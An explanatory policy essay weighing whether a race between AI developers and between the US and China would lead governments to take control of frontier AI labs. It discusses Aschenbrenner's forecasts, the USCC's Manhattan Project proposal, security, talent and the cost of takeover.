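# Would a race between AI developers put governments in charge of AI development? The arguments for and against

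## What does the claim say, and who leads AI development now?

Private companies, most of them American, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems. They pay for the work with investors' money and their own revenue, and they decide what to build and when to release it. Since 2024, some writers and officials have predicted that governments will take over this work as AI grows more valuable and rivals race to build it, or have demanded that they do so, roughly as the US government took charge of making an atomic bomb in the Second World War. Others expect the same race to keep private companies in charge.

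Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and a private lab is a company that develops them on the terms just described. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all of that work.

### The leading developers

The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead AI development. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests and ranks AI models, uses an index that gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general ability. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 points, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 50. The one-point gap between first and second means little, but Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places between them. Two other American developers, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, had no model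 in the top six.

The leading Chinese developers include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Zhipu. They compete largely by giving away model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. The company had promised to publish that model's weights but had not yet done so.

How far these firms lag behind is disputed. Artificial Analysis put the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model at 12 points on its index, up from 3. In the same announcement, it moved 60% of the index to test questions that are private or whose answers are withheld. Developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen, so the earlier gap may have been smaller partly because of familiarity with public tests.

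The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) gave a more alarming account in a November report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, writing that the United States can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. One of its main examples is a model from the Chinese firm Zhipu. An American developer said in September that the model could build complete software attacks by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. Five months is close to six, so the example hardly proves that the lead has gone, but it does suggest that a capability one company judged too dangerous to release can be free to download within half a year. The committee also reported that the leading Chinese firms have support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute (the chips and data centres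 that train and run AI).

### A race between companies and a race between states

Developers are in a race if each believes that a rival may get there first and that coming second would put it at a disadvantage, even if nobody has declared a race. "Race dynamics" means the resulting pressure to move faster by training the next model sooner, buying more compute, hiring away researchers and shortening the time between finishing a model and selling it.

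A company that would rather slow down has reason not to do so alone. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, observes that the leaders of the major developers are calling for a slowdown and government regulation while their companies keep competing. People caught in a race might well behave this way, because they want a rule that binds everyone. But market leaders might also do so if they can afford to comply with regulation and smaller rivals can't, so the calls are weak evidence of motive.

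Companies race for customers and revenue, while states race for military and economic power, using tools such as export controls, subsidies and espionage. Either race could happen without the other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would compete hard even if China had no AI industry, and two governments could race each other even if each country's developers had merged into one.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, distinguish races between companies from races between countries. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. They compare four possible futures, listing "corporate racing" among the drawbacks of continued private development and "arms race" among those of a US national project. If they are right, a government that merged its country's AI labs would end the race between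 them but enter one with other countries.

The race between states may not have a single goal, either. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, China, constrained by US export controls, is competing "on a different axis" by concentrating on spreading cheap open-weight models that come close to the frontier. *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress on trade and security, makes a similar argument. In its account, cheap open models speed the use of AI in Chinese factories, logistics and robotics, and China's industrial strength in turn reinforces its AI strategy. Washington could therefore lead in model capability while Beijing led in use, and each could still think it was losing.

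### Where the forecast came from

The best-known version of the forecast comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on how to control superintelligence and then founded an investment firm focused on AGI. In June 2024 he posted a series of essays titled "Situational Awareness". Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, counted 165 pages and warned that he relied on "lots of speculation and projection". In the chapter on government, *IV. The Project*, he argues that no start-up can handle superintelligence and predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028.

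Aschenbrenner expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily and Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars. Neither had happened by 21 May 2026, the cutoff date of *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, in which Dubach compares the essays with events. Dubach treats the verdict on the political predictions as provisional because some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines had not yet passed.

Five months after the essays, the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* made an official proposal. The first of its ten key recommendations was for Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, a reference to the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The Commission wanted the executive branch to have the money and authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI supplies a "DX Rating",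 the top grade in a system that moves defence orders ahead of others. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report as a whole.

Its definition of AGI requires systems to match or exceed people in every cognitive domain and "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence than to AGI in the sense used above. The Commission specified little about who would run the programme. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that it would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that "we sort of left that to the executive branch". The Commission has continued to cover China's AI industry, including in a chapter of the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026).

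### A ladder of government involvement

A contract can make a government one of many buyers or give it control of a whole industry, so calling an effort a "project" leaves the government's role largely unclear.

| Rung | What the government does | Who decides what to build and release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer | Buys models or services for its own use | The company, which can turn the contract down |
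| 2. Regulator | Sets rules for developers, such as duties to report or to guard model weights | The company, within the rules |
| 3. Tester before release | Examines a model before the public can use it | The company, unless the tester can block a release |
| 4. Part owner | Holds some of the shares | The company, with whatever voice the shares give the state |
| 5. Director of the work | Sets the goals, pays most of the cost and decides on use | The government |
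| 6. Sole owner | Holds the whole company | The government, if it chooses to use its power |

The US government already does some of what is in the lower half. It buys models, and since June 2026 it has had a voluntary scheme for testing them before release. The Super Intelligence Force that President Trump set up in the autumn adds little formal power. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no statutory authority and no budget.

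The ownership rungs also have advocates. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly suggested that leading AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls for the sixth rung, nationalisation, which strictly means transferring ownership of a private company to the state. He wants this because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold.

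Development becomes government-led at the fifth rung, where the government sets the goals, pays most of the cost and decides how the AI is used, regardless of who owns the company. The Commission's programme would count as government-led if its contracts set the goals and covered most of the cost; otherwise it would be a very large purchase.

Ownership and control can each exist without the other. A state with 5% of a lab's shares may have no control over it, while a tester with the power to block a release can stop a product without owning any shares. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner doubts that his project would involve literal nationalisation. He compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which have private shareholders and build weapons to the government's order. A state could also own a lab outright and leave the managers to run it for profit, in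 which case the sixth rung would bring less state direction than the fifth.

American law may offer a route to control without purchase. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) raises the possibility that the government could use it to create a single AGI project, by compelling companies to accept contracts. China has its own routes. Beijing can make a private lab work like a national asset "without changing the nameplate on the door", in the words of The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

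That essay describes a somewhat different sequence of steps, based on control alone. Governments first find out what labs are doing, then attach conditions to training or release, then integrate the labs into classified and military work. They consider seizing the labs only if all this fails or a crisis strikes. Share ownership plays little part in the sequence because the essay's central question is who has the authority to decide that a model is safe enough to release.

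Cases just below the fifth rung are the hardest to classify. According to an essay in the Cairo Review, the most likely American outcome would resemble the defence industry, with labs staying private but taking on security clearances, mandatory reporting, classified work and an obligation to put the government first in a crisis. If the companies still chose their own research goals and paid for most of the work, development would not be government-led. But it would be soft nationalisation, meaning growing government control over private labs without a transfer of ownership, and the essay says this is already under way. Two people could look at the same arrangement in 2030 and disagree about whether the forecast had come true, unless they had agreed beforehand where to draw the line.

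Government-led projects also vary. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) answer the Commission by comparing the Manhattan Project with the Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon, and they prefer Apollo as a model. The government led both, and each cost roughly 0.4% of US gross domestic product a year, equivalent to about $100 billion today. But the Manhattan Project was a secret military effort to make one weapon, while Apollo was public and civilian and produced technology with many other uses.

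In a total state effort, which goes further than Apollo did, the government merges the labs under one command, mobilises national resources and classifies the work. Doubting that Washington would go that far is not by itself a reason to doubt that it would lead some kind of project.

### The weak and the strong reading

The claim that racing leads to a government-led project could mean that racing raises the chance of such a project (the weak reading) or that it makes such a project more likely than continued private development (the strong reading).

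Suppose, for example, that the chance of a government-led project is 10% without a race and 30% with one, and that private development continues in every other case. A race would then triple the chance of a government-led project, so the weak reading would be true. But private development would still be more likely, at 70%, so the strong reading would be false.

In symbols, let G stand for a government-led project, C for continued private development and R for a race:

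- Weak: Pr(G | R) > Pr(G | no R)
- Strong: Pr(G | R) > Pr(C | R)

On the weak reading, a race makes government control of AI development more likely than it would be without one. The strong reading is that, if there is a race, governments are more likely to take charge than not. If a rival's advance pushes a government towards taking charge, that supports the weak reading, but to judge the strong one we also need to know how likely a takeover was to begin with. Much of the argument for a government project describes this kind of pressure and then assumes that a takeover would follow.

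A government-led project could also be more likely than private development without being more likely than not, because other outcomes are possible. Barnett and Scher's four futures include an internationally agreed halt, and a slowdown that states impose by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. If the chances in a race were 40% for a government-led project, 35% for private development and 25% for a halt, the strong reading would hold even though the project was less likely than not. If the chance of a government-led project were 60% with or without a race, because AI's military value alone would bring the state in, the second inequality would hold even though racing had no effect on that chance.

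Either reading also needs a date, because a forecast without a deadline can't be proven wrong. Aschenbrenner gives one, and he goes beyond even the strong reading by calling the project inevitable. Barnett and Scher claim less. They expect governments to become more involved as AI gains military and economic importance, and they have seen no credible account of how today's light regulation could last. But a government can become much more involved without reaching the fifth rung. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* takes no position on likelihood, and notes only that experts disagree and that a plausible scenario deserves preparation.

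People who agree on the forecast can disagree about whether such a project would be good. Aschenbrenner presents his main claim as a prediction, though he also considers the project the only sane option. Barnett and Scher also expect the state to intervene, but they rate a US national project as high-risk for loss of control over AI, for war, and for lasting harm such as a stable authoritarian regime.

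## Why would a race bring the state in?

Leopold Aschenbrenner calls himself a believer in the American private sector who would almost never want heavy government involvement in technology. In *The Project*, the Situational Awareness chapter on government, he makes an exception for superintelligence because he puts it in the same class as nuclear weapons. His case has four premises and a conclusion:

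1. AI becomes decisive for military power.
2. A rival state is close behind.
3. Private labs cannot keep their models from that rival's spies.
4. No government will leave such power to company executives.
5. So the government takes control.

If each premise were 80% likely given the ones before it, all four would hold only about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The chance of a takeover could be higher than that, because a government might also take over for other reasons, such as mass unemployment. But Aschenbrenner believes a takeover is inevitable, and this argument supports that conclusion only if every premise is close to certain.

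### Would AI decide wars?

Aschenbrenner expects the entire US arsenal to be obsolete by the early 2030s. He imagines AI that hacks better than any person, and swarms of stealthy drones that could destroy a country's nuclear forces in a first strike. A lead of a few months might then decide a war, and a government that left AI to the market would be relying on the market for its defence.

AI's known military uses are more modest. The Cairo Review cites reports from June 2026 that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spy agency, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Spies looked for such weaknesses long before AI. A model that finds them faster may be valuable enough that a state would insist on having it, but finding them faster is far from enough to decide a war.

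A technology can also be decisive even if the state doesn't develop it. Boeing built the B-29 bomber in the Second World War and later used its bomber technology in the 707 airliner. Aschenbrenner himself gives this example, and adds that private firms help make parts for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one. In both cases the state controls the weapon and leaves much of the work to companies.

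Civilian and military uses are harder to separate with AI, because the same model can write software for a bank and search for flaws in the software of a power grid. If developers can reliably keep the dangerous abilities out of the public version, a government can reserve the military version for itself and leave the rest alone. Otherwise, every frontier model could also be used as a weapon, and the case for controlling the whole lab is much stronger.

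### How close is the rival?

Analysts disagree about how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, but whether a government steps in depends more on what its officials believe about the gap than on its true size. The two governments can also alarm each other. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts see Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon and the presence of Anthropic engineers inside the NSA as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override its security claims. American analysts often see Beijing's influence over its labs as nationalisation in all but name. Each government can then cite the other's conduct as a reason to take more control of its own labs, even if neither had planned a takeover.

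Some of the American alarm may be unfounded. The same essay reports no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in their country's military industry, though outsiders would probably struggle to find any.

The US government has not acted as if a close rival were about to gain a decisive weapon. Dubach points out that it scrapped a rule on exporting AI chips in May 2025. That December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China chips equivalent to its powerful H200 in return for a 25% levy. Officials may not have thought AI would be decisive, or they may have cared more about revenue and trade. Either possibility weakens the forecast, because even if its premises are true, the government won't take over unless officials believe them.

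### Can private labs keep spies out?

Aschenbrenner considers the threat of theft almost enough on its own to make a government project necessary. He argues that a private company probably couldn't keep its model weights safe if stealing them became Chinese intelligence's top priority. The labs would need extreme vetting and constant monitoring of staff, rooms built for classified work, physical protection for data centres, and help from US intelligence agencies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure such a project, goes further, claiming that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab.

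An informant who penetrates a developer might pass on research ideas and training methods without being able to copy the weights. That would save a rival some research time. If the rival got the weights, it would have a finished model, though it would still need enough compute to run the model widely.

Even if the labs can't protect themselves, a state can guard a company without running it. Anthropic (2025) asked the US government to help protect the country's AI infrastructure and intellectual assets from foreign threats. In the same submission it asked for investment in a commercial AI industry, so it evidently saw no conflict between state protection and private control. Defence contractors already have private shareholders and security-cleared staff. Governments also lose secrets, so it is uncertain how much safer the model weights would be under government control.

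Dubach raises a more basic objection to the nuclear comparison. A bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium-239, and states could control the supply of both. But anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them without limit, and AI methods spread through published papers and reverse engineering. A secret government project would publish less, but it couldn't make secret what researchers everywhere already know.

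### Would a government leave this power to executives?

Aschenbrenner asks his readers to imagine Elon Musk in command of the US nuclear arsenal. He thinks the head of a lab with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, perhaps without the staff's help, because AI would by then be doing most of their work. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained American governments for two centuries, and he trusts them more than the labs' own rules, which, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". Dubach takes this to refer to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, some 700 employees threatened to resign, and Altman was back within five days.

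People with quite different politics share the worry. Ackerman, who wants to nationalise the AI companies, attacks Anthropic for proposing that regulators block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. He presents this as permission to harm up to 50, a hostile reading of a proposal to give regulators more power. But he has a point that an AI company is the one proposing the threshold.

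In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer observes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control. If people made such calls about technologies that stayed private, similar calls about AI are weak evidence that governments will take control of it.

The US government's actions are better evidence, and they support both sides. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The company wrote that, as far as it knew, these limits had not affected any government mission. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth nevertheless threatened to use the Defense Production Act against it (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). If Anthropic was right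 about the missions, Hegseth was objecting to the company having a veto at all, as the premise would lead one to expect.

In September, though, Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord, which Trump called "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to read the auditors' findings. The accord states only that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time.

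So at least one government is, for now, leaving a great deal to executives. Aschenbrenner could reply that today's AI is not superintelligence, and that federal officials would step in if a lab built it tomorrow. But if AI were by then powerful enough for a chief executive to overthrow the government, officials who had waited might be unable to take charge. His forecast depends on officials becoming convinced that they should step in while they still can.

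### Why take control and not just regulate?

A government that accepted all four premises would want power over frontier AI, but it could demand better security, inspect models and block releases without directing the work. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do AI research and improve faster and faster. He imagines leaders who see ambiguous warning signs in their latest model and consider delaying the next one by three months, just as they receive intelligence reports that China has stolen the weights. He argues that such decisions need something closer to a wartime chain of command, though he isn't confident that a government project would make them well.

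His conclusion therefore depends on the speed of progress as well as on the four premises. He concedes that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly, so someone who expects slower progress could accept his claims about war, China, spies and executives and still think the labs will stay in charge.

Uncertainty about speed might also lead a government to wait. In *Import AI 473*, Clark summarises a paper from the research organisation RAND that advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, because much about the next phase of AI is unknown. Officials who took that advice might prepare for a takeover without carrying it out, since a takeover would be hard to undo.

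A government could also take control without any public decision. Officials from an intelligence or defence agency might visit each leading lab and ask, politely and unofficially, to follow its progress. The labs would know that American laws on exporting military technology are broad enough to make refusing risky, and neither side would want a fight in Congress. As the models improved, the officials could ask for more. Officials whose job is to watch the balance of power would probably take AGI seriously before most elected politicians did, and would have less need to explain themselves in public.

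This argument rests on fewer assumptions than Aschenbrenner's. It assumes only that governments will want control of AGI once they see it as a route to power, and that they can put pressure on companies within their borders. Governments might still act too late. If labs in many countries were close to AGI by the time governments recognized its importance, no single state could control them all, and if progress were very fast, even a lab's own government might not act in time.

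### How competition between companies adds pressure

Rivalry between companies would give a government reason to intervene even if no foreign state were in the race. Protecting a lab against a capable spy agency takes time, because the lab has to vet its staff, isolate its systems and accept slower experiments. The lab bears the whole burden, while much of the harm from a theft falls on the rest of the country. If it spends three months on security while a competitor doesn't, it loses customers, and the spies can steal a similar model from the competitor.

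Suppose three labs have equally good models and each faces a 30% chance of theft, independently of the others. The chance that a spy agency gets at least one model is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If one lab cut its own risk to 10%, the overall chance would fall only to about 56%, because the other two would still face a 30% risk each.

Safety testing creates the same difficulty. All the labs might prefer that everyone spend another three months checking a model before release, but each has a reason to skip the checks if it expects a rival to skip them. Aschenbrenner wants the leading country to be able to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems. He notes that Western labs would have to coordinate to do so, and a government can make them coordinate.

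Companies have their own reasons to be careful. A lab may lose sales if its model is stolen, or go out of business if its model causes a disaster. But these incentives cover only the company's own losses, and they weaken if being careful would mean dropping out of the race.

People inside the labs have asked for outside help. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that about 1,337 employees, including senior people from all the major Western labs, signed a statement asking the US government to help pace AI progress. In June 2026, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Anthropic also argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI work. But a rule binding every company would satisfy much of both requests while letting the companies keep running their own labs.

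### An illustration: when would a takeover protect a lead?

A government takeover might make a country's models harder to steal, but it would also take time. The numbers below are invented to show how the two effects trade off.

Let L be the country's lead over its rival in months. Let d be the delay a takeover causes while officials merge labs, move researchers to secure sites and clear them for secret work. Let p be the chance that the rival steals the leading model under private control, and q the chance under state control. If a theft wipes out the whole lead, the expected lead is:

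- under private control: (1 − p)L
- after a takeover: (1 − q)(L − d)

Suppose a developer is L months ahead and theft would erase its lead. A state takeover would cut the chance of theft from p to q but shorten the lead by d months. On average, the takeover preserves more of the lead when (1 − q)(L − d) > (1 − p)L. For example, if it cuts the chance of theft from 60% to 20% but shortens the lead by four months, it preserves more of the lead only when the developer starts more than eight months ahead.

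| Lead before takeover (L) | Expected lead, private control | Expected lead after takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.4 months | 1.6 months |
| 8 months | 3.2 months | 3.2 months |
| 12 months | 4.8 months | 6.4 months |

The takeover helps if the lead is 12 months, makes no difference overall at 8 and does harm at 6. Its delay uses up four months however long the lead is, while the better security saves a share of whatever lead remains. A close race can therefore be a reason against a takeover, even though it would frighten officials into considering one.

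As long as state control makes theft less likely, the break-even lead is (1 − q)d / (p − q). If the state could cut the chance of theft only to 40%, the break-even lead would rise from 8 months to 12. If the chances of theft stayed at their original values but the delay were 12 months, the break-even lead would be 24 months. A 12-month delay is plausible. The physicist Leo Szilard, who helped persuade the US government to look into an atomic bomb, believed that short-sighted and slow officials had set the project back by at least a year.

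The example also leaves out the option of the government helping to guard the labs without taking them over. Suppose this help shortened the lead by only one month and cut the chance of theft to 35%. The expected lead would then be 3.25 months for a country that started 6 months ahead and 7.15 months for one that started 12 months ahead. Both are longer than the expected leads under private control alone or a takeover. With these numbers, a takeover would beat assistance only if the country started more than 17 months ahead.

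Several other omissions could change the answer in either direction. Merging the labs would pool their compute and researchers, which might speed up the work and make d negative. The rival might respond to a takeover by accelerating or by attacking data centres. Spies might steal the model before the takeover, or steal only part of what they needed. The value of a lead may also not rise steadily with its length. If six months were enough to win a war and five were not, a government would care about its chance of keeping six months rather than its average lead. A government might also take over for reasons unrelated to its lead, such as making the people in charge answer to voters.

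### The forecasts for 2026 and 2027 so far

Aschenbrenner expected the government to respond slowly to AI at first, then suddenly. He compared this with the Covid-19 pandemic. In early March 2020, the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. The comparison supports his point about timing better than his point about government control, because Congress sent most of that money to households, businesses and local governments, and the companies that made the vaccines stayed private.

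Only part of the sequence he laid out for AI has happened. The most revealing evidence about the mood in Washington is *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an Axios report of 6 December.

| Forecast, June 2024 | Date given | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving | 2025 or 2026 | Well supported: the best score on a test of graduate-level science rose from 60% when he wrote to 94% by May 2026, according to Dubach |
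| Key AGI breakthroughs leak to China | Within 12 to 24 months, so by June 2026 (Axios) | Unclear: in VandeHei's report, intelligence officials still speak of theft as something that could happen |
| The mood in Washington turns sombre | Around 2026 or 2027 | Partly true: alarm among security officials, optimism from the president |
| The government project is under way and its core researchers have moved to a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not yet, with time remaining |

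In September, Trump was still playing down the need for new rules while prominent AI leaders asked for more oversight, according to Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026). But his administration had been talking privately with the labs since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei reports that the administration asked them to pause that work and that the matter stayed secret for months. It is unclear whether all of them did pause.

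These events look more like the quiet route to control than like Aschenbrenner's Project. Security officials became alarmed before the president publicly showed any concern, and they made a request instead of issuing an order. The labs kept their researchers, their money and most of their freedom to choose what to work on.

The administration has at times used the forecast's language. In November 2025, an Energy Department official described the planned Genesis Mission as "equivalent" in importance to the Manhattan Project or the space race, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Plans ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost US AI Development* (2025). The mission had government laboratories use AI for science and made no changes to the private labs.

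Aschenbrenner attached dates to his forecasts, and Dubach finds the ones about computing and energy more convincing than the ones about politics. That is some reason to doubt the political forecasts whose dates haven't arrived yet. Aschenbrenner's record on technology also shouldn't make his forecast about governments much more credible, since he could be right that AI will soon be far more powerful and still be wrong about what officials will do.

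### Four triggers to watch for

The Cairo Review essay names four triggers that could bring the state in: a capability threshold, loss of visibility, military dependence and a geopolitical shock. These could move Washington towards classified development inside the labs and government say over how the labs allocate their computing capacity, or even towards a takeover. The essay gives examples of each trigger, but people could still disagree about what would count.

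A capability threshold is a widely recognised point at which a model becomes dangerous. Such a model might find previously unknown software flaws, make biological engineering much easier, or pursue long research projects by itself. The threshold is a stronger trigger for state involvement if the developer admits that general release would be unsafe, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A high test score shouldn't count by itself. A reasonable standard would require both the developer and government testers to find that the model can do the dangerous thing in realistic conditions, and that the usual safeguards don't reliably prevent it.

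Governments lose visibility when they learn too late about a major training run, a jump in ability or a release, or when they can't evaluate it independently. One example would be a secret model that officials discovered only after an accident. The encryption findings don't count as a loss of visibility because the labs reported them, but officials knew only because the companies chose to tell them, and companies could choose not to next time. A government that can see what the labs are doing has less reason to seize them, and a commentary in Lawfare, an American legal publication, describes the Trump administration as moving, if inconsistently, towards "dominating AI by understanding it".

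Armed forces become dependent on frontier models when they could not carry on work such as cyber operations, targeting, logistics or warning of an attack if a supplier withdrew. Heavy use alone does not make them dependent. Once they are, the state will want guaranteed access and the power to override a company's refusal. After its quarrel with Anthropic, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models and would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider", Fortune (2026) reported. It could switch because competing labs offered alternatives. It would be in a much weaker position if one lab pulled far ahead, or if all of them refused the same request.

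The essay's examples of a geopolitical shock are a Chinese breakthrough, a major loophole that gives a rival access to compute abroad, and evidence that a rival has integrated frontier models into its military or intelligence systems in a threatening way. A Chinese model clearly ahead in cyber operations would be a shock, as would proof that China was running a stolen American model. Another cheap Chinese model a few months behind the American leaders would not be much of a shock, since Washington has already seen several.

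Of the four, only the geopolitical shock requires a foreign rival. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would alarm even a government with no competitors, and an army can become dependent on AI in peacetime. Racing still makes both more likely to happen soon, because companies reach dangerous capabilities earlier and armies adopt new tools faster when they fear falling behind. It also makes loss of visibility more likely if companies give outsiders less time to examine a model. This supports the weak reading, that racing raises the chance of a government-led project. But some of the pressure on governments would exist without a race, so attributing all of it to racing would exaggerate the effect.

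## Why might a race keep AI development in private hands?

A government that fears losing an AI race has a reason to seize the labs, but it also has a reason to leave them alone, because a clumsy takeover could lose the lead that officials wanted to protect.

### A takeover costs time

In the earlier example with invented numbers, a takeover that delayed development by four months did more harm than good to a country with a short lead. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, a blogger who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, describes what might cause such a delay.

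In jhallard's imagined case, the US government forces Anthropic to retrain a model so that it no longer refuses certain military work. Nobody goes on strike, but people stop working late, write to each other more formally and document their decisions to protect themselves. The job takes twice as long, though that figure is an informed guess. Three or four senior people then leave within a month, and the lab reorganises to cover their work, which slows teams that had nothing to do with the order. Later, classified work brings security clearances, which create barriers between colleagues.

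In early 2026, jhallard estimated that the US led China in AI by about seven months. The US government spends a great deal of money and diplomatic effort on chip export controls to protect that lead, and it could lose several months of it by handling a takeover of AI development badly.

But jhallard also expects the early slowdown to be invisible to the government. Officials would receive the model they had ordered and have no way of knowing how much sooner it could have come, so the slowdown would hardly have deterred them from a takeover. The argument is therefore a better reason to think that a takeover would go badly than to think that nobody will try one.

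### Researchers could leave

An AI lab's value lies largely in what its researchers know and have never written down, so seizing a lab would secure less of its value than seizing a steel mill would. By jhallard's estimate, a researcher at the 99th percentile may earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so researchers there can leave for a rival. Meta hired top researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but it still had no model in the top six this October. If high pay alone could not get Meta a leading team, a government offering civil-service salaries would probably struggle to build one too.

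Many of the most important researchers are already rich enough to quit, and some choose employers on principle. Anthropic was founded by senior staff who left OpenAI over safety. More recently, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, 100 OpenAI employees and 856 Google employees signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". The signers urged their employers to refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Signing a letter is much easier than resigning, so the numbers are better evidence of employees' opinions than of how many would quit.

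Whether researchers stay also depends on where else they could work. If the state puts pressure on one lab, its researchers can join a competitor in the same city, but if it takes charge of every American lab, they would have to move abroad, work on open-source models or give up frontier research. Many of them are on work visas, which gives the government more leverage over them. A takeover of the whole industry might therefore keep more of the staff than a takeover of one company, although the government could not legally force them to work 80 hours a week.

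jhallard, who makes the talent argument, also gives the best reply to it. Every frontier lab is trying to automate its research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers falls apart under pressure, but one that depends on 15 executives overseeing automated research is much more like a defence contractor, and the US government has decades of experience with those. The government can replace a board or threaten an executive with personal liability. It could also wait until automation had removed the staff's power to object, which jhallard calls "nationalization by patience".

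A race makes each top researcher more valuable now, but it also pushes the labs to automate that researcher's work sooner. If the reply is right, the threat of resignations would protect private control for only a few years. That protection would be weakest when AI is most powerful, which is when Aschenbrenner expects the government to step in.

### Rivalry between labs produces much of the progress

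The leading labs improve partly because they are already successful. The best model attracts many users, who generate data for training the next one. Their payments help the lab raise money for more compute. A model that writes better code also helps the lab's engineers build its successor faster. A lab that falls behind loses some of each advantage, so labs have strong reasons to keep up. A single national lab would not face this pressure from domestic rivals.

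The economist Tyler Cowen made a related case in a March 2026 column. As TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026) summarises it, top-down control produced the atomic bomb, but private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state is far more powerful. This is good evidence that companies can do the work, but much weaker evidence that governments can't, because no government has run its own frontier lab on a comparable scale. China's example is better evidence of what governments choose, since a state with great power over its companies has so far left them to build the models.

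Competition could also survive under government direction. The Pentagon could set a goal and pay three labs to compete to meet it, as it has long done with aircraft makers. The argument from competition is therefore strong against a total state effort, which merges the labs, but much weaker against other government-led projects.

### Thierer's forecasts and preferences

In a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, Adam Thierer makes a broad case against government control. He names four dangers, each of which combines a prediction about the effects of government control with a view about what is worth protecting.

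| Danger | What he expects government control to do | What he wants to protect |
|---|---|---|
| Less innovation | Officials pick winners, reviews and licences slow down new firms, and a regulated monopoly sets in | The freedom to experiment without permission |
| Cronyism | Companies put their effort into pleasing politicians | Markets in which customers decide who succeeds |
| A weaker country | Private investment and creativity decline, and so does the American lead | American leadership in technology |
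| Threats to speech | Officials put pressure on companies over what their models may say | The public's access to AI free of government influence |

The forecast about cronyism is better supported than the one about innovation. The Trump administration recently used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. For innovation, Thierer relies heavily on the example of the internet, which he credits to entrepreneurs who were free to experiment. That describes the internet's commercial growth well, but the Pentagon paid for the network it grew from.

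All four forecasts describe what would follow if the government took control, and none gives a reason to think that it won't. Several of the facts Thierer reports are evidence that it will. He writes that the administration had obtained direct stakes or "golden shares", which carry special powers, in a dozen companies within a year, and that senior officials had held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits.

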